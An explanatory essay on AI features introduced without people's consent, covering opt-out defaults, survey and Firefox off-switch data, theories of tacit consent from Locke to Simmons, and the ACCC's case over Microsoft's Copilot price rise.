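# AI introduced before people can choose: consent, reversal and the timing of adoption

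## How AI reaches people who did not choose it

Artificial intelligence (AI) often reaches people who have not asked for it. A software update installs it, an employer buys it, a stranger wears a device that uses it, or a company builds a data center for it at the edge of town. Long before AI, philosophers and economists asked when it is acceptable to introduce a technology this way. Their answers depend largely on whether people gave permission and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

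One morning in November 2026, Colette, a woman described in Schulz (2026), *How to wipe AI from your life*, finds that her iPhone updated itself overnight. Clumsy machine-written summaries now sit on top of her text messages, the phone proposes replies, and American public holidays have filled her calendar. She wanted none of it. The rest of her day is invented, but it is based on real products. She looks something up on Google, and a paragraph written by a language model appears above the links. At work she joins a Microsoft Teams video call, and the colleague who set it up has left the AI note-taking on. A friend writes on WhatsApp, which also contains a chatbot that she cannot remove. On the way home she passes a man in camera glasses, and that evening she turns on lights powered by a grid that also supplies a data centre. She chose the phone, and arguably the job, but nobody asked her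 whether she wanted the AI.

### What people mean by AI

People who object to "AI" often mean something narrower than engineers do. Machine learning is software that works out patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It has sorted spam and translated web pages for many years, and Colette presumably doesn't object to her spam filter. Generative AI is machine learning that produces new content, such as a summary, a reply or a picture.

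Users treat translation and generative AI differently when they can choose. In February 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave users a way to block its AI features individually or all at once. Few people used it. But according to Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, most people found translation useful and were more likely to block features closer to generative AI. He suspects that the act of creation is what divides people. His explanation is plausible, but it is a guess based on one browser's users.

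The boundary between generative AI and other software features is blurry in practice. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network inside today's chatbots, in 2017 as a way to translate text. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2026) describes a main switch that blocks generative features, and it lists translation among them, alongside the chatbot sidebar. Firefox users can turn translation back on by itself. Gmail's control is less precise. According to Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools*, the one setting that removes everything resembling AI also turns off the spelling and grammar checker.

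The narrow meaning of AI can also leave out more serious cases. A public agency may use older machine learning, with no chatbot, to score benefit claims for fraud. A claimant whom that system wrongly flags has more to complain about than someone annoyed by an AI summary.

### Features inside software people already have

Deployment means putting an AI system into real use in a product, workplace or public service, for example by adding AI summaries to everyone's messages. When a company deploys AI in software that people already own, their say mostly depends on the default, the setting that applies to a person who does nothing. An opt-in feature is off until the person turns it on, and an opt-out feature is on until the person turns it off. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* describes three states for a feature: "Available" means that users can see and use it, "Enabled" that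 they have opted in, and "Blocked" that it is hidden.

Companies sometimes ship the same software with opposite defaults. Google's "smart features", which among other things let its Gemini assistant draw on a person's files and mail, are off by default for people in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They are on by default for organisations elsewhere. The law probably accounts for much of this difference, since Google names the user's consent as its legal ground for these features in Europe. Whatever the reason, the opt-in version works, which makes it hard to argue that the features need to be on by default.

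In these cases the vendor decides to introduce AI to customers who signed up for something else. How hard it is for them to refuse varies a great deal. By autumn 2026 there was a small genre of guides to removing AI, including Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life*, for the British consumer group Which?; Kenney's *How To Turn Off Gemini In Gmail In Your Google Account* (2026); and Medina's *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp* (2026). Vendors publish instructions too, but Google says in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that users cannot switch off Overviews, the paragraphs above the search results, because they are a core feature of Search.

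| Product | If the person does nothing | How to refuse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | On, since recent updates | One main toggle, with others for single features | Consumer Reports |
| AI Overviews in Google Search | On | No off switch; a filter shows plain links, one search at a time | Google |
| Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Drive | Depends on the region | One setting for all three; Chrome and Google Photos have their own | Kenney |
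| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Present | No removal; users can delete their chats with it | Medina |
| Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | On | A checkbox in each program, on each device | Morgan |
| Recall, which saves snapshots of activity on some Windows computers | Off, unless the person agrees during set-up | Nothing to do, or one switch later | Morgan |
| Galaxy AI on Samsung phones | Present | A toggle for each tool, on one page | Consumer Reports |
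| AI features in Firefox | Available | One switch, which also covers future features | Mozilla |

Much of the burden is inconvenience. A person with a personal Microsoft account who wants to remove Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, from a laptop has to uninstall the app and then change a setting in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. On a second laptop, they have to untick the boxes in Word, Excel and PowerPoint again. Morgan reports that Copilot in the Office programs is by far the AI feature that Which? members most often ask its advisers to remove. It is also not always clear what a switch does. Microsoft was testing one for its Edge browser in October 2026, and *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI* (Vivek, 2026) pointed out that the company had not specified exactly what it turned off.

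Consumer Reports calls Apple's features easy to turn off, but Schulz found the changes in the latest iPhone software, iOS 27.2, difficult to opt out of. An owner who avoids them by declining the update may also miss security fixes. Switching search engines is easier. Singh (2026), in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI*, recounts how Google itself pointed a user who wanted AI-free results to a rival, DuckDuckGo. Leaving WhatsApp is harder because the user's friends are still on it.

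Refusing a feature and refusing to supply data for it are also separate acts. According to James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collect users' conversations to improve their responses and leave users to opt out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people should always be able to opt out. With Meta's products, people may be able to refuse the training but not the feature. Webwise, an Irish internet-safety site, explains how to object to Meta's training on public Facebook and Instagram data, but the same guide reports no way to hide the chatbot in WhatsApp.

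### Decisions by employers, schools and agencies

People using a work or school account cannot control many of these switches. Morgan notes that they may not see the Copilot option at all, because it depends on how the organisation has set up Microsoft 365. Google gives an organisation's administrator a console to turn smart features on or off for its users. The organisation can decide to leave users some choice. In a version of the instructions from early 2025, Google let users change whatever default the administrator had picked.

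When an institution adopts AI, it affects people well beyond its staff. A hospital that adopts transcription software also adopts it for its patients, and an agency that automates its letters does so for everyone who receives one. Raicu, in *From "Surprise and Delight" to "Startle and Dismay"*, mentions a conference app that booked AI-generated meetings for attendees at random. An attendee can delete the app and lose little. An employee who refuses may be risking the job, a pupil cannot easily change schools to avoid a piece of software, and a benefit claimant has no second agency to go to. People lose the most by refusing when the institution has no competitor, as is usually the case with a public agency.

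Institutions can ask for consent properly when rules require it, as research on human subjects shows. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, Kane (2026) describes a standard under which researchers tell participants what a study is for, how it will store their data and what the risks are, and participants in nearly all studies may withdraw at any time. AI can make this standard harder to meet. If a video service automatically transcribes an interview, the researcher may be unable to say what the company will do with the participant's words. Kane finds that meaningful opt-out is almost non-existent in unregulated consumer apps.

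### Other people's AI

A person can switch off all her own AI features and still be subject to someone else's. In a Teams meeting, only an organiser with the right licence can turn off the AI tools. Endicott (2026) reported in *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap* that these organisers got simpler controls in July 2026. Everyone else on the call can ask the organiser, stay quiet or leave.

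People on the street often have no choice about whether camera glasses record them, and avoiding the glasses altogether would mean staying indoors. Newer models flash a light while they record, but Shanahan (2026), in *Welcome to the tech consent crisis*, observes that many passers-by will not know what the light means and that others will miss it. Helen Hester, a professor of gender and technology whom Shanahan interviewed, asks what consent could mean for people who never use a system but are still processed by it.

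A phone that uses AI to summarise incoming messages processes what the sender wrote, though the sender may have chosen an encrypted app so that only the recipient could read it. EFF wants AI built into devices kept out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't fully protect the sender, because the recipient's opt-in exposes the sender's words too.

On 7 July 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, launched Muse Image, an image generator that could draw on photos from every public Instagram account unless the owner opted out. Strangers could therefore decide to use a person's photos, and the owner had to know about the tool in order to refuse. Veiga (2026) reported in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* that users shared instructions for opting out, the Hollywood actors' union told its members to change their settings, and Meta withdrew the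 feature that same week.

### Data centres and the grid

Some AI features run on the phone or laptop, but much of the AI in these products, including the big chatbots, runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. Companies choose the sites, and utilities and local authorities approve them. The data centres affect their neighbours and everyone on the same power or water supply, including people who do not own a phone. Raicu lists energy, water and public health among the concerns, and quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, guessing that data centres will eventually cover much of the world unless they go into space.

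When a shared supply such as electricity runs short, somebody has to decide who gets it first. A hidde.blog post about the Firefox switch claims that data centres had priority over hospitals during the 2025 power cut in Spain, and that AI advocates have lobbied the Dutch government for similar priority. One blog post is weak evidence for the claim about Spain, but even if it is wrong, no setting on a personal device changes the order in which a grid restores power. People can refuse a data centre only by moving to another town or acting collectively, and some American towns have held votes on the matter.

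### Consent, reversal and timing

Did the people affected consent, and did they have to? Full consent is permission that is informed, voluntary, specific and open to withdrawal. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who gave Shanahan a nearly identical list, thinks technology companies' requests for consent usually fail at least a couple of these conditions. Colette's overnight update meets at most the last one, since she can look for the toggles afterwards. For the neighbour of a data centre, it is not even clear what individual consent would involve.

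A deployment can also be hard to undo. Even simply turning off a feature may not fully reverse it. Google tells users that what it learned from their data while improving a smart feature may persist after they switch the feature off. Reversal is harder for an office that has rearranged its work around an assistant or let go of the people who used to do the task.

The last question is when a society should adopt a technology whose harms it cannot yet see. Waiting may reveal those harms, or they may appear only once people use the technology.

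Asking people first and letting them back out later can partly substitute for each other, because both let people stop what they do not want. Weak consent therefore matters less where backing out is quick and complete. Meta never properly asked Instagram's users, but the feature was gone within days, and the lasting damage was probably small, apart from any pictures that strangers had already saved. Getting that result also took a public outcry and a union. Where nobody can back out, people can refuse only before the deployment, and the consent obtained then, however weak, has to justify everything that follows. A deployment that is easy to reverse at first can become hard to reverse as people come to rely on it, often without anyone noticing when the change happens.

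## What people say about AI and what they do when given an off switch

The guides to removing AI are based on the assumption that many people never wanted it. Surveys in Britain and the United States partly support this, since more people there worry about AI than welcome it, and many say they hold back from using it. Yet only about one in a hundred Firefox users turned on the browser's switch for blocking AI features.

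Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. Many economists trust choices more, because people give up nothing by answering a pollster and don't have to act on what they say. But a choice reveals a preference only if the person noticed the choice and could easily have chosen otherwise. Either condition may fail with AI features.

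### What the surveys found

*AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey that bears most directly on refusal. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults between 12 and 15 June 2026 for King's College London and the research programme Responsible AI UK. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% deliberately limit how much AI they use, and 70% think it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. The share who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52%, while the share who see more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. Only 29% felt positive about AI, compared with 51% for wind turbines, another technology introduced without the permission of each person affected.

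The 42% figure covers anyone who limits their use of AI, from people who avoid chatbots altogether to people who rely on one all day but keep medical questions out of it. Generation Z, the youngest adults in the survey, are more likely than Millennials or Boomers to use AI regularly and also more likely to limit their use, which suggests that limiting does not generally mean refusing. The most common reason for limiting was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working the way one already does (22%). The word "compliance" suggests that some people had rules at work in mind.

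The 70% figure measures whether people believe they could refuse AI, not whether they want to. Someone who enjoys AI can also think it unavoidable. The figure is still the most relevant one here because it covers exposure to other people's AI, which no setting on a person's own phone can stop.

American polls have asked more about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. In late September 2026, 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly".

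The Pew Research Center got almost the same answer from a separate sample. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults, in which 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% thought it was advancing too slowly and 16% were unsure. In May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cited an Economist/YouGov poll that put "too quickly" above 70%. Roughly two thirds is therefore a fairly solid figure for the United States, but asking about pace is a poor way to find out whether people want AI in their own software. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might be worried about weapons or unemployment and quite happy with the assistant on their phone.

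Pew also found that about half of American adults (49%) use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and that about a quarter use them daily. Pew changed the question slightly in between, but probably not enough to explain a rise that large. Still, 59% have little or no confidence that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Attitudes have not improved as use has grown, either. In another survey in June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier.

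Britain looks similar. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* describes worries about privacy and trust, though half the population uses AI every week. Opinion elsewhere is more positive. Axios quotes Stanford data in which 59% of respondents worldwide expected AI to do more good than harm in 2025, so the claim that people did not want this applies only to some countries.

### What Firefox users did

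When Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became Mozilla's chief executive, he talked about bringing AI into the browser. Users objected loudly, and he quickly released a way to turn it off. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* lists five features the controls cover: translation, the chatbot sidebar, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggestions for grouping tabs, and previews of the key points behind a link. A user opens the settings, selects "AI Controls" and flips one toggle. The setting persists through updates, but the controls exist only in the desktop version.

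Enzor-DeMeo writes that in the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features. He does not say whether he is counting all Firefox users or only those on desktop computers, or whether the 1% and the 3% overlap. Some 96% or more did neither. The company is adding AI to its browser and so has some reason to like that number, but Enzor-DeMeo warns against taking it as a sign that people love AI.

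That reading has a more basic problem, because users who leave Firefox's AI features in their default state, which Mozilla calls "Available", are not using AI. *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, a post by the product manager Stefan (stef), invited users to test the switch before its release. A reply in the thread, apparently also his, explains that available features are visible but that nothing runs or downloads until the user opts in. TechSpot's *Firefox 148 rolls out promised AI kill switch* also describes AI as disabled by default. The switch therefore mostly removes buttons and prompts, along with any models the user has already downloaded.

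The gap between what people say in surveys and what they do with an off switch may therefore be smaller than it looks. Someone who sees the chatbot button and never clicks it is limiting their use of AI, and could be among both the 42% in the British survey and the 96% in Mozilla's figures.

The people who felt most strongly may also be missing from Mozilla's count. In the same thread, several users said they were moving to LibreWolf, a rival browser they described as free of AI, and one described searching Firefox's hidden settings after each update to disable new features. People who had already left, or had already disabled everything by hand, did not need the new toggle. Others complained that Mozilla had buried the setting and put a confirmation screen in front of it. These are a few dozen vocal people, so their comments can't be used to estimate how many people the count misses. Firefox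 also attracts people who care about privacy, who should be keener on an off switch than the average computer user, which makes the 1% more surprising.

### Why so few people used the switch

Inertia is an obvious possible explanation, and the best-known evidence for it comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan in April 1998, putting 3% of their pay into a preset fund unless they declined. People hired during the previous year had to sign up for the same plan. By mid-1999, 86% of the automatically enrolled were saving, against 49% of those who had to sign up. About three in five of the automatically enrolled savers had kept both the preset contribution and the preset fund, a combination that hardly anyone had picked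 when employees chose for themselves.

Changing the default moved participation from 49% to 86%, so neither figure measures how many employees really wanted a pension. If Firefox users behave like those employees, few would have changed Mozilla's default AI setting, even if it had blocked the features. But inertia also limits AI use in Firefox, because users have to start a chatbot themselves.

Perhaps people object to what AI does to society but see no point in turning off a browser feature, because that wouldn't prevent harms such as job losses. Pew's figures are consistent with this. 40% of Americans expect AI to affect society negatively over the next twenty years and 16% positively, while for their own lives the split is closer, at 31% to 23%. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, even heavy users of AI gave more negative answers about it (34%)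 than positive ones (23%).

If that is right, people should act when they can affect what they object to, and to some extent they do. Axios reports, citing the data service Heatmap Pro, that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. But a data centre can also raise its neighbours' electricity bills, so people may oppose one without having any view about AI. And the Britons who limit their AI use mostly gave personal reasons, especially privacy.

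The features in Firefox are also mild. People have little reason to resent a browser that offers to translate a web page or name a group of tabs. Enzor-DeMeo observed that users were more likely to block the features closest to generative AI, and Which? found that its members most often ask how to get rid of Copilot in Office, where the assistant sits inside the documents they are writing. Both suggest that people object more to intrusive features. If so, a comparable switch in a more intrusive product would get much more use. Microsoft could test this by publishing how many people untick Copilot.

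The gap between what people say about AI and what they do may also come from the vagueness of the word "AI". In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked which technology first came to mind, and about three in ten people named chatbots. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, and only 3% named search engines, although 60% of the same sample read the AI summaries above search results. Someone thinking of *The Terminator* can tell a pollster that AI alarms them and then translate a web page. Even Mozilla is inconsistent about whether translation counts as generative AI. If vagueness explains the gap, people's answers should change considerably when the question names a feature.

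Finally, people may accept AI, whatever they tell pollsters. Chatbots are better evidence for this than search summaries, because people usually have to open a chatbot themselves. Among American adults, 30% think chatbots help their productivity and 5% think chatbots hurt it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users see a benefit.

The other half of the country does not use chatbots. In *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 60% of these non-users give lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information and 45% distrust of the answers. Two thirds think they are unlikely to start within a year. Only 29% give not knowing how as a major reason, so better training would not persuade most of them to start.

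Not all regular users accept AI. *The Imminent Burst*, an article in the King's College London student newspaper Roar News, quotes a respondent to the British survey as saying "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing". One comment proves little, but people like this respondent would be counted as satisfied if usage were taken as a measure of satisfaction.

### An experiment that would decide

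Inertia alone does not explain why people block chatbot-like features more often than translation, so the features themselves, or what people take "AI" to mean, must also matter. General acceptance does not fit the finding that heavy users are more negative than positive. But the figures published so far cannot distinguish inertia from acceptance of the particular features in Firefox, because people who don't mind a feature and people who never open the settings both leave the switch alone.

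Random assignment would help. Suppose Mozilla divided new installations into two groups by chance. In the opt-out group, the AI features are available and a person can block them. In the opt-in group, Firefox blocks them and a person can unblock them just as easily. Let *a* be the share of the opt-out group who block the features, and *b* the share of the opt-in group who unblock them. In the simplest model, a fraction *s* of people keep whatever setting they find, and of the rest a fraction *q* want the features. Then

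*a* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*) and *b* = (1 − *s*)*q*,

and solving the two equations gives *s* = 1 − (*a* + *b*) and *q* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

Enzor-DeMeo's essay supplies *a*, about 1%. Nobody has supplied *b*, and the answer depends almost entirely on it.

| Share who unblock AI when it starts blocked (*b*) | Share who keep any setting (*s*) | Share of the others who want AI (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 50% |
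| 10% | 89% | 91% |
| 50% | 49% | 98% |

All three rows are consistent with what Mozilla has published. If 1% of users unblocked the features, hardly anyone would be making a choice, and the few who did would be evenly split. If half unblocked them, it would be accurate to say that users had accepted the features.

The model is crude. It depends on the assumption that people who would bother to switch off an irritating feature would also bother to switch on a useful one, and it doesn't show what people who never change their settings would prefer. Adding a third group, who must choose when they install the browser with neither answer preselected, would help show this. One user in Mozilla's thread proposed a similar choice, as a courtesy rather than an experiment. Some people would click anything to close the screen, but a large majority for either answer would be hard to dismiss.

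Mozilla could test whether people's worries are about society by asking the same participants the pollsters' questions. If participants who think AI is moving too fast block the features no more often than everyone else, their worry is probably about something other than the browser. Asking half of the participants about "AI" and the other half about "page translation" would show how much the word itself matters.

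Some evidence that is easier to collect would also be useful. Mozilla could publish the share of users who have opted in to each feature, which would show whether the 96% are using the features or ignoring them. Google sets opposite defaults for its smart features in different regions, so it could compare how many people change the setting in each. That comparison would be much weaker than a randomized one because countries differ in many other ways.

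### Why neither number measures consent

Even a perfect experiment would measure what people want, which doesn't settle whether they have consented. A person consents by giving a particular party permission for a particular thing, whatever she feels about such things in general. A patient who dreads surgery can consent to an operation, and an AI enthusiast can refuse to let her doctor's software record an appointment.

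People who answer a poll give a general opinion about AI, not a decision about whether to install a particular feature. A quarter of Americans think AI is developing at about the right pace and 64% think it is developing too fast, but neither group has thereby accepted or refused AI summaries of their text messages. Some people's favourable answers also can't count as permission from others.

A usage figure is closer to consent because it records something people did. But consent must be informed and voluntary, among other things, and a count of users includes people whose use was not. One in ten American adults is not sure whether they have ever read an AI summary in their search results, so they can hardly have agreed to it. In *'Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked'* (Hale, 2026), students report feeling pressure to use AI, and many would ban it if they could, but they still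 count as users. So do employees whose managers expect them to use it. Pew found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for work, but its figure does not separate those who chose to from those who did not.

An off switch that few people use is harder to interpret. Enzor-DeMeo concludes that people care most about having a way out, more than about using it. His figures do not establish that, because 1% use would also be expected if most users had never heard of the switch. He may still be right that the switch matters, since staying with a product means more when leaving is easy and people know they can leave. The useful figure for judging consent would be how many of the other 99% knew the switch existed and could have used it without giving up anything they needed.

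## When using a product counts as consent

Not turning a feature off is a kind of silence, and philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about when silence counts as consent. They were mostly asking whether people agree to obey a government just by living in its country, but their answers also apply well to software.

### Four conditions

By consenting, a person allows someone else to do something they otherwise may not do. Suppose a clinic wants to use AI software to transcribe appointments. It needs a patient's permission to record her, and her agreement gives that permission only if it meets the four conditions of full consent.

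To consent to a clinic's speech recognition software, a patient has to understand what she is agreeing to. She needs to know that the software records her, who keeps the recording, and anything else likely to change her mind, but not how speech recognition works. Her agreement also has to be voluntary, meaning that nobody threatens her and she has a reasonable alternative. If the only clinic in town turns away patients who refuse the software, her agreement is weak evidence of consent.

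Consent is also specific, so a patient who agrees to transcription has not agreed to let the clinic sell the recording to a company that trains AI models. She must be able to withdraw her consent, too. A patient can't withdraw consent to an operation after the surgeon has finished, but she can withdraw consent to recording halfway through a visit by asking the doctor to turn off the microphone.

A person who signs a form consents expressly. Tacit consent is permission that others infer from conduct, such as continued use. When a company adds AI to software people already have, tacit consent is often the only kind it could claim.

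### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeping passenger

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people are naturally free and that nobody can come under political power without consenting to it. Hardly anyone explicitly promises to obey a government, so he counted use as a form of consent. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or just travels on its roads benefits from its government and, in Locke's view, tacitly agrees to obey its laws for as long as the benefit lasts. A company that treats continued use as acceptance of new terms is making much the same argument.

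David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that consent is the best foundation a government can have, but that very few governments had ever had it. He argued that staying in a country implies consent only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice", and people born under a government generally don't think it does. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on daily wages also can't realistically emigrate. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep, and whose staying there doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority, because he would have to jump into the sea and drown to escape it.

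Colette was also asleep when her phone updated itself. But she could look for the settings to turn the new features off in the morning, so she could still back out.

Hume allowed one fairly good case of tacit consent, that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. Similarly, a customer who buys a Microsoft subscription that already includes Copilot has agreed to more than a customer who had subscribed for years before Microsoft added it.

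The usual source for a test of consent that works on particular cases is a 1976 paper by the American philosopher A. John Simmons. In his example, which Ward repeats in *Consent and Voting*, a chairperson proposes moving next week's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and the silence binds them all. Lecture notes from Pomona College use a similar case and explain that silence counts as consent there because everyone knew in advance how the others would understand it.

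Simmons set five conditions for silence to count as consent. Between them, IAPSS's *Tacit consent individual will and political obligation* and *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quote all five, which in plainer words are:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. The person has a definite and reasonably long period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
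3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

Silence does not count as tacit consent if objecting is too difficult or harmful, as when a chairperson asks objectors to signal by cutting off an arm at the elbow. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons did not think that living in a country meets the conditions for tacit consent. George Klosko, in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, likewise thought that people meet such conditions only in unusual cases.

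### Microsoft 365 in Australia

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that bundles Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and online storage. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced that prices would rise at each subscriber's next renewal. The Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued. It alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal turned on by telling them, in two emails and a blog post, that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. They could also move to a "Classic" plan, which kept the existing features without Copilot at the old price. Subscribers had to open their Microsoft account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page to find it. If all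 2.7 million were on annual plans and stayed on the more expensive version, they would together pay between A$108 million and A$135 million more each year.

These are allegations, but Microsoft does not contest the facts that matter most for consent. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis of the defence by the Australian law firm Maddocks, reports that Microsoft admits or does not dispute the price rises, the wording of the emails and the blog post, and the fact that none of those messages mentioned the Classic plan. The dispute is over how to interpret these facts.

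The ACCC gives the example of a Personal subscriber whose plan was due to renew on 19 April 2025. She received the first email on 9 January and the second on 13 April, and Microsoft then charged her A$159. Did she tacitly consent to Copilot?

Simmons's chairperson asks whether anyone objects, whereas Microsoft only announced a change. The subscriber could see that she would pay more unless she cancelled, so she knew that the renewal depended on her, but Microsoft never asked whether she accepted Copilot. Microsoft's own defence makes it harder to call her silence consent. It argues that delivering new features is "the essence of a subscription software model", and if that is right, it had nothing to ask her about. She can hardly have known that her consent was needed if Microsoft itself thought it was not.

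She had plenty of time, more than three months from the first email, but she did not know how to object to Copilot without giving up Word. Microsoft replies that its emails directed subscribers to information about managing their subscriptions, and that a blog post and a support article in January 2025 mentioned the Classic plans. A keen reader of its blog might have known about them. But the company emailed subscribers about cancelling and left them to find out about Classic themselves, and the case for tacit consent fails most clearly on this point.

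The second email gave her a clear deadline for cancelling, two days before the renewal date. Microsoft gave no date for Classic, saying on its blog only that it was available for a limited time.

Moving to Classic took only a few clicks, but one of them was on a button marked "Cancel subscription", which people who want to keep their software will avoid. From January 2025 subscribers could also turn off Copilot in a setting, though this did not lower the price.

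Objecting could have harmed the subscriber, since Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the ACCC, said that the Office apps are essential to many people's lives and have few substitutes. But Simmons rules out only extremely harmful consequences, and losing Word is far less harmful than losing an arm, so Microsoft probably meets his condition. Voluntary consent in the fuller sense needs a reasonable alternative, and the most reasonable one was the plan that Microsoft left out. Hume's remark about imagination also applies, because the subscriber decided on the basis of the choice she believed she had. A cheaper plan that she didn't know about could not make her silence stronger evidence of consent.

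A looser account of tacit consent would make it easier for Microsoft to claim that subscribers consented. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can overturn. On this account, a company could presume that subscribers who say nothing are content. But silence is good evidence of contentment only if discontented subscribers would have spoken up, and most of them would not have known what to ask for.

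### The apology and the state of the case

Soon after the ACCC sued, Microsoft sent subscribers an email that expressed regret, described the plans without AI and offered a refund to eligible subscribers who switched. "In hindsight, we could have been clearer", it told the Australian technology news site iTnews. Subscribers who did nothing would stay on the plan with Copilot, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*.

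The refund email comes much closer to the chairperson's question. Microsoft told subscribers about both plans, and switching would cost them nothing. Subscribers who read the email and didn't switch can fairly be said to have consented, though some surely never opened it. The share who switched would be the best available estimate of how many had objected all along, but probably a low one, since some people who objected wouldn't get around to switching. When iTnews published its article, nobody knew how many would switch.

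By 20 July 2026, when Maddocks published its analysis, Microsoft had filed its defence and the Federal Court had not ruled. Microsoft describes Classic as a "retention offer", a deal for customers who are already leaving. It also calls Classic a downgrade, because the plan would receive no further AI updates and Microsoft would eventually discontinue it. Retention offers are common and companies don't usually advertise them, but they are normally discounts, whereas Classic let subscribers keep what they already had at the price they already paid. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle, because a message that lists a customer's choices but omits a materially cheaper one can be a misleading half-truth.

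The court will decide whether Microsoft misled subscribers, not whether they consented. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*, Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung list three alleged misrepresentations: that subscribers had to accept Copilot, that they had to pay more, and that they had only two options. Even if Microsoft defeated all three claims, for instance by persuading the court that Classic was too minor to mention, the subscribers' silence would not amount to permission.

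Britain is at an earlier stage. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on 27 July 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, an annual Microsoft 365 Personal plan costs £84.99 in Britain with Copilot and £59.99 in the Classic version. On its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA stresses that it has made no finding and promises an update by the end of the year.

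### Taking consent back

Australian subscribers who missed the Classic plan could in principle switch later, but the ACCC points out that Microsoft controls which plans exist and what they cost. It is hard to measure how easily people can withdraw consent in general. The best recent evidence concerns the sale of personal data, where many American states require companies to let people opt out.

Kraczon and Sherman (2026), in *Good Luck Opting Out*, examined the opt-out processes of 38 companies for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. Fifteen were data brokers, which collect and sell information about people. The others included social networks, AI developers, dating apps and sellers of surveillance technology. Each researcher separately visited every website in a clean browser session, followed the opt-out process until just before the final submission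 and checked it against two dozen criteria. They then compared notes.

| Obstacle to opting out of data sales | Companies, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Confusing or misleading language | More than 20 |
| No clear link in the privacy policy | At least 17 |
| No clear link on the homepage | At least 15 |
| Several separate forms for a full opt-out | At least 15 |
| No clear statement of what the opt-out does not cover | At least 14 |
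| A login or payment first | At least 11 |
| A privacy form with no specific choice to stop data sales | 6 |
| A box or toggle already set to allow them | 4 |

The data broker Epsilon made people submit separate forms to stop it selling and sharing their data. Spokeo, which sells profiles of individuals, warned that information might reappear after removal and advised people to keep checking. Someone who has to opt out again every few months has hardly withdrawn consent. The dating app Bumble had its "Do not sell or share my personal information" toggle set to off, but coloured it in a way that could make users think they had already opted out.

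The study doesn't test whether people can switch off AI features, and a dating app's data settings may be a poor guide to Copilot's. Kraczon and Sherman picked companies whose data could put people at risk, so the counts don't describe companies in general. The sample of 38 includes Google and Meta twice, as social media companies and as AI developers. The researchers didn't submit any requests, so they couldn't see whether companies honoured them. Many people in a data broker's records never consented, so opting out is their first chance to refuse.

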